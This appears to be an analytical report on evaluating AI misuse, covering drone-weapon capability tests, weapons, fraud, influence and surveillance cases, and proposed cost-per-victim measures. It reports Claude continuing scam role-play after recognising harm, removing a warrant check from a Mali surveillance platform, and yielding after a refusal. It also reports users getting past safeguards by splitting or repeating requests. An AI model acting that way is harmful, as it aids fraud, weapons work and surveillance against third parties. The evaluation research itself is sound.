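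Scientists who answer truthfully may still not know what their work is for. The Soviet Union's secret weapons programme, Biopreparat, employed thousands of researchers, and most of them thought they were doing basic or defensive science. If they had been using an AI model, asking them about their purpose would have exposed very few of them.

For each case, evaluators should separately record how dangerous the research would be if misused, what kind of institution is involved, whether the user has access to biological materials, and what the user hid and from whom. They should record intent as unknown unless there is direct evidence, such as a stated plan to hurt people. A case with unknown intent can still help evaluators decide what to test, but they should not count it as an attempted attack.

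This distinction quickly disappears in retelling. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* states that scientists had used the models "to develop biological weapons", although Anthropic had described only research with an uncertain purpose.

### Conventional weapons: the tests

In the same month, Anthropic published tests of two military skills. One set covers finding people from their photographs and posts, which has more to do with surveillance, and the other covers weapons. *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) explains that the company concentrated on drones partly because its investigators had found people misusing Claude to work on them.

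In each weapons test, a model writes software for a small simulated drone and gets a fixed number of flights to improve it. After every flight, the model receives the kind of data an engineer would collect and changes its code. In one test the drone must hit a vehicle, in another it must drop an object near a target, and in the third it must reach a destination when satellite navigation is unreliable.

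| Result | Opus 5 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Kimi K3 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit a parked, easily visible vehicle | 80% | 70% | 53% | 15% | 5% |
| Hit a vehicle moving at road speed | 47% | 20% | 17% | 1.6% | 0% |
| Hit a vehicle, average of nine settings | 20% | 13% | 10% | 1.6% | 0.7% |

All the models did much better at dropping an object on a fixed target, and even Kimi K3 got within five metres on 83% of flights. No model could reliably hit a camouflaged or evasive vehicle. When satellite navigation failed near the destination, Opus 5 got within five metres of it on about a third of flights, while Kimi K3 typically finished more than 100 metres away.

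Opus 5 did better than both Mythos models at hitting vehicles, although the Mythos models are Anthropic's most capable class. Opus 5 made smaller changes between flights and tested its code on a simple simulation it had written. An evaluator who tested only the model with the best general scores would have underestimated what the company's other models could do.

The hit rates include early flights, when the software was still unfinished, so they can understate how well the finished software performs. Suppose a model's software misses on its first six flights, the model fixes the fault, and the software hits on the next six. The score is 50%, but the finished software, which an attacker would use, might hit every time. Anthropic scored the navigation test on separate flights after development had finished, and the same figure for the other two tests would be useful.

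These are also tests of a model working alone in a simulation. Anthropic describes the results as a floor, because real users have the internet, existing software and their own judgement. That is reasonable for the software, but simulated cameras and wind are simpler than real ones, and users would still need an airframe and an explosive. The company acknowledges that it did not measure uplift directly. It could do so by giving engineers the same simulator, letting half of them use a model, and comparing how many flights each group needed.

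### Conventional weapons: the cases

Anthropic described six cases. Only one of them closely matches a test.

| Case | Use of Claude | How far the work got | Nearest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons cell in northern Yemen | Guidance software for rockets and missiles | Test-fired a rocket, apparently without success | Guiding a drone, a partial match |
| Russian freelancers | Software for a swarm of attack drones | Simulation and code on real circuit boards | Guiding a drone, a close match |
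| Chinese naval project | Specification and long proposal for an anti-torpedo system | Drafts for a manufacturer's approval | None |
| Chinese air-defence project | Software to rank radar and missile sites as targets | Twelve versions | None |
| Russian procurement manager | Finding suppliers and disguising the final customer | Mixed, with one order described as shipped | None |
| Chinese intelligence writer | Research on foreign microwave weapons | Briefings for senior officials | None |

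The Yemeni cell divided engineering work among several copies of Claude, with one writing code, another doing research and a third checking the code. Within hours of the failed test, the cell asked Claude what had gone wrong. Safeguards blocked many but not all of its requests. Anthropic has no evidence that the cell put a working weapon into service, but Anthropic's view of the rest of the programme was limited.

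In the four cases of weapons development, users already had relevant expertise and access to hardware. They wanted to do engineering work faster or with fewer people, so testing whether an amateur could build a missile would not measure the help they wanted. The drone tests are more relevant because they measure whether a model can do the work of a scarce software engineer, but they leave out much of what the users asked for. For example, users in the naval project had Claude play a hostile reviewer of their proposal, then used the criticisms to improve the next draft. The Russian buyer automated clerical work, such as comparing prices for about 40 items per tender.

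Evaluators could test this kind of help at little risk by measuring how long people take, with and without a model, to find suppliers for an invented company that faces invented export rules. Anthropic says the procurement case was hard to detect because each request looked mundane, so evaluators could also test whether safeguards detect the purpose behind a series of such requests.

For conventional weapons, the record is better evidence of demand than it is for biology, because a guided rocket has a clear purpose. It is weaker evidence of results than of demand. The one reported field test of a weapon seems to have failed, and nobody knows how long the same engineers would have taken without Claude. Bans may also have come too late to stop some of the work, because the Yemeni cell had already built a simulation toolkit that did not need Claude and the Chinese air-defence researcher was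 running another model on an internal network.

### Explosives and the Las Vegas case

Police established that the man behind the Las Vegas explosion of January 2025 had asked ChatGPT about explosives, but not whether the answers helped him. He was serving in the US Army's special forces, so he may have known more about explosives than most people. A search engine might also have answered the same questions.

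The questions that police released could help to settle the last point. Evaluators could put them to a current model and to a search engine, then ask bomb-disposal experts whether the model's answers were more accurate, more complete or quicker to obtain. If the model's answers were no better, the case would count as an attacker using AI with no sign that it made the attack more dangerous.

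## Fraud, influence campaigns and surveillance: frequent misuse and how it is tested

Developers have published more cases of fraud, propaganda and spying than of weapons work. The people in these cases mostly used AI to do familiar work with less labour. Most evaluations instead test whether one message or conversation succeeds with one person. As a result, persuasion tests tend to overstate what influence campaigns gain from AI, and scam and surveillance tests tend to understate what fraudsters and governments gain.

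Anthropic's September 2026 report has nine influence cases, ten surveillance cases and one fraud case, compared with 11 cases on biological and conventional weapons. All seven cases in OpenAI's February report concern scams, influence campaigns or approaches to officials under a false identity. In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reported two Chinese campaigns, and in July its *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) reported a Cambodian scam network. In August, *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* (Paganini, 2026) reported another campaign, which promoted a fake index of countries' "sovereignty". The companies choose which cases to publish, so these counts show that such misuse is common but not its share of all misuse.

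### Two romance frauds

OpenAI divides a scam into three stages: making contact, stirring up emotion and extracting money. The Cambodian group that targeted Indonesian men used AI in all three.

| Stage | What AI did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | Wrote advertisements for a fake dating agency and played a flirtatious receptionist | Aimed the advertisements at men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining |
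| Emotion | Wrote and translated romantic and manipulative messages | Ran chats on Telegram and passed each man on to a "mentor" |
| Money | Wrote daily reports on each victim and the final sum to take | Set the sums, demanded ever larger payments, then blocked the victim |

ChatGPT also translated between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff. OpenAI thought the targeted advertisements were a key reason the scam attracted victims. AI did not make those advertisements any cheaper to place.

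The evidence of losses comes from the scammers' own messages, and even individual sums need checking. One letter told a victim to pay 20.5 million rupiah. OpenAI's caption gives this as $12,000, but it was worth roughly $1,200 at the time.

The network in OpenAI's July report ran romance, investment and gambling scams and also impersonated the police. It advertised "chatter" jobs in Cambodia, so AI had evidently not replaced the people who talked to victims. Some of these workers may have been trafficked, since users kept records of staff debts and discussed escape attempts. Forced labour costs a gang little, so AI may save such a gang less than it saves a small fraudster who pays wages.

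The Chinese studio with more than 20 dating apps automated much more of the conversation. In two weeks of April 2026, Claude sent about 2.36 million messages posing as more than 4,700 invented people, according to Anthropic. The messages reached at least 25,000 users, an average of at most about 94 each. About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real people, whom the studio paid to make video calls and follow users on social media so that the apps looked genuine. Users bought coins to keep chatting, but Anthropic did not say how much they spent.

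Each exchange looked like ordinary role-play. Claude stayed in character in nearly all the exchanges Anthropic sampled, including some in which users disclosed serious illness and Claude had recognised the harm in its reasoning. To find this problem, a test would have to include the app's standing instructions, its payment system and a long conversation. An evaluator who only counted how often a model refused to write a scam message would miss it.

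### How far influence campaigns spread

Investigators rate influence campaigns on the Breakout Scale from the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation. The scale runs from Category 1, for campaigns whose content stayed in one community on one platform, to Category 6. Category 4 means that the content reached mainstream media.

| Campaign | Main use of AI | Category |
|---|---|---|
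| Kenyan political posts | Batches of 50 posts | 1 |
| Chinese posts on American data centres and tariffs | Comments and cartoons | 1 |
| French agency's 70 fake news sites | Writing and rewriting articles | 2 |
| Fake news for rural Bangladesh | Automated batches of headlines and stories | 3 |
| Russian-run radio content in the Central African Republic | Scripts, posts and staff appraisals | 4 |
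| Iranian articles under false names | Editing articles and pitching them to editors | 4 |
| Russian front organisation in Latin America | Internal reports | 5 |

The campaigns with the highest ratings relied on people or outlets that already had an audience. The radio station in the Central African Republic had been broadcasting since 2017, with money from the Wagner mercenary group. The Iranian operators placed nearly 100 articles in real publications, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* (2026). The Russian front in Latin America had local researchers.

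In February, OpenAI put two campaigns at the low end of Category 4 because news sites in Argentina and Africa carried their articles, although their social media posts had attracted little attention. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) nevertheless later described the Iranian and Latin American operations as the first high-impact campaigns that OpenAI had reported.

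A user at a Russian content farm had ChatGPT write seven posts from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. The most popular post had over 2,600 times as many views as the least popular (over 150,000 compared with 57), and its account had over 700 times as many followers (over 600,000 compared with 827). Six posts are too few for firm conclusions, but the number of followers, rather than the use of AI, seems to explain most of the gap in views.

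The Breakout Scale measures how far content spreads, so it can miss campaigns that aim to silence one person. The Chinese law enforcement user whom OpenAI banned described provoking a dissident, Hui Bo, into arguments on X and then filing thousands of complaints against him. X had restricted Hui's account by late November 2025, although OpenAI could not confirm that the complaints were the cause. The user had asked ChatGPT to polish reports about such work, so AI may have had only a clerical role in this attack.

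### Surveillance with fewer staff

Government surveillance involves collecting information, deciding whom to watch and writing reports, and Anthropic found officials and contractors using Claude for each of these tasks. Governments can benefit from this use of AI without deceiving or persuading anyone.

One operator in China used Claude to compile files on Catholic, Tibetan Buddhist and other religious figures across Asia. Anthropic says a unit that once had many teams of analysts had shrunk to a single office producing thousands of investigations a month. In another case, someone who knew no Arabic tried to recruit informants in Syria to report on Uyghur soldiers. Claude wrote messages in the local dialect, translated the replies and advised on whether the deception was convincing.

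In Mali, the consultant's platform covered about 25 million SIM cards on all three national networks. At the consultant's request, Claude removed the warrant check from the part that compiles a file on any phone number. Building such a platform would normally take a team of engineers.

These cases provide good evidence of what governments wanted and what Claude produced, but less evidence of what happened to the people under surveillance. For example, a Chinese police academy student got Claude to help select ten private citizens for "control", which can mean interrogation or close monitoring, but Anthropic did not report whether the police acted on the list.

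Anthropic's Jacob Klein thinks AI makes state surveillance cheaper without fundamentally changing whom governments target, according to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*. Most published cases fit this view, as they involve familiar targets such as dissidents and minorities. But a government that can afford to monitor more people may eventually include those it once considered too unimportant to watch.

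Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian who was building spyware, but it was less consistent when the user split the work into harmless-looking pieces. In the Chinese police case, it refused at first but gave way when the student asked again. A test of single, openly harmful requests would therefore overstate how well safeguards work against people who split up or repeat their requests.

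### What the existing tests measure

Phishing tests usually count clicks or replies, though a click is only the first stage of a fraud. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, sent emails to 101 volunteers. Of those who received an email that AI had researched and written by itself, 54% clicked the link. Emails from human experts did equally well, while generic phishing emails got 12%. Each group had only about 25 people, so the AI could have been noticeably better or worse than the experts.

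*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the recorded romance scams. The researchers interviewed 145 insiders from scam operations and estimated that 87% of the labour was routine conversation that AI could take over. In a small blinded trial, participants chatted for a week with human operators and AI agents. Compliance with requests was 46% for the AI agents and 18% for the humans. The trial was too small to measure the difference precisely, and complying with a researcher's request is easier than handing over savings. Still, the result suggests that fraudsters could automate the long middle stage of a romance scam without losing victims.

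The largest persuasion study is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). Nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with one of 19 models, and the researchers measured their opinions before and after. Special training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27%. Tailoring the argument to the individual had little effect. The methods that increased persuasion also tended to make the models less accurate.

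Participants in that study had agreed to a conversation, whereas a covert campaign has to attract attention first. Suppose a chatbot moves the opinions of people who talk to it by 10 points on a 100-point scale, but only one in 1,000 people who see the campaign's posts talks to it. The average change among everyone who sees the posts is then 0.01 points. An evaluator who assumed that everyone who saw the posts also talked to the chatbot would overstate the campaign's effect a thousandfold.

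Companies' safety frameworks treat persuasion inconsistently. In April 2025, OpenAI dropped it from the capabilities its Preparedness Framework tracks, preferring to rely on usage rules and investigations. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its framework that September. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI also lists harmful manipulation as a risk for developers to assess. None of these documents set a separate threshold for ordinary fraud or for state surveillance.

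Some tests for fraud and surveillance exist. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024), a public set of 110 harmful tasks for AI agents, includes fraud as one of its 11 categories. Anthropic's usage policy bans surveillance without consent, and the company has tested whether models can find people from fragments of information. Tests cover some of the skills involved, but they seldom measure how many victims or targets one operator can handle.

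The frameworks' focus on severe events partly explains this. If a model helped fraudsters take $1,000 from each of a million people, the total loss would be $1 billion, but no single theft would look like a catastrophe.

### Were fears of AI propaganda overstated?

There is so far little evidence to support fears that convincing fakes would soon swing elections. In May 2026, Google wrote that the attempts it had seen to use its models for influence campaigns had not created "breakthrough capabilities", and that it had not found the resulting content in circulation. Google found other campaigns using AI, including a pro-Russian one that apparently cloned real journalists' voices, but it treated the voice cloning as an improvement to an old tactic.

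Studies of the 2024 elections reached similar conclusions. The Alan Turing Institute's *AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2024) identified 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the British general election and 11 in the European and French elections combined, but found no evidence that they had changed the results. Kapoor and Narayanan's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024) found that half of the examples had no deceptive purpose. People could have made much of the deceptive material cheaply without AI.

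These studies looked for visible fakes, so they could have missed less obvious uses of AI. Before Moldova's parliamentary election in September 2025, a former editor at the Russian state outlet Sputnik used Claude to produce articles and spread false claims about the country's president, and readers would have had no obvious sign that AI was involved. According to Anthropic, one post that matched Claude's text drew about 2,000 views, and other Russian outlets carried similar stories.

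Small effects on opinion are also very hard to detect. The sample-size formula for uplift trials gives about 65,000 people in each group to reliably detect a rise in a candidate's support from 50% to 51%. In a real election, exposure to propaganda is not random, and people who follow a partisan channel may already agree with it. The evidence is enough to reject claims of a dramatic change in those elections, but it cannot rule out a shift that would matter in a close race.

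AI can also help propagandists produce more for their effort, even if no single article becomes more persuasive. *Generative Propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examined a Russian-linked website that began using OpenAI's models in 2023. The site then published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and a survey experiment with 880 people found that the articles remained about as persuasive as before.

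However, the French agency's articles attracted hardly any engagement, and extra articles achieve little if nobody reads them. Volume matters more when each message goes to a different target, as in a scam, than when thousands of articles compete for the same readers.

### Measuring the cost of each victim

Fraudsters approach people only when they expect to take more than they spend. Suppose one target in 1,000 pays $2,000, an average of $2 per target. If a worker's time costs $5 per target, the scam loses money. If AI cuts that cost to 50 cents, the scam becomes profitable, and the fraudsters can approach as many people as their advertisements and accounts will reach. More people are then defrauded, even at the same success rate, because targets who were previously unprofitable are now worth approaching.

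An evaluator could measure this directly with

cost per successful scam = total cost of the operation / number of people who pay

In a hypothetical test, volunteers agree to receive simulated scams at unannounced times over several months. They can pay only from a play-money account. Two teams of testers, only one of which can use AI, get the same budget and contact separate, randomly chosen groups of volunteers. The evaluator counts all the testers' working time and their spending on model fees, advertising and accounts. Afterwards, the evaluator explains the deception to the volunteers.

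| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per target | $4.00 | $0.40 |
| Targets who pay | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Cost per successful scam | $400 | $50 |
| Victims from a $20,000 budget | 50 | 400 |

The AI would score slightly worse than the human team on a test of message quality, because a smaller share of its targets pay, but it produces eight times as many victims on the same budget.

The result depends heavily on costs that AI does not reduce. If $3 of the original $4 goes on advertising and AI cuts only the remaining dollar of labour to 10 cents, each target costs $3.10 and each successful scam costs about $388, almost as much as without AI. An evaluator who left out advertising could therefore greatly exaggerate the danger from a scam like the one in Indonesia.

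The full test would be expensive because it would need many volunteers. At a 1% success rate, 1,000 volunteers would yield only about ten payments. A cheaper test could measure how many conversations one person can manage, with and without AI, before targets stop replying. It should use long conversations and include the transfer from AI to a person for video calls, since the dating-app studio still needed people for those calls.

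The same approach can work for surveillance if evaluators measure the hours an analyst needs to produce an accurate file on an invented person. For influence campaigns, a better measure is the cost of each genuine reader, because the French agency could have written its articles for almost nothing and still paid a lot for each person who read one.
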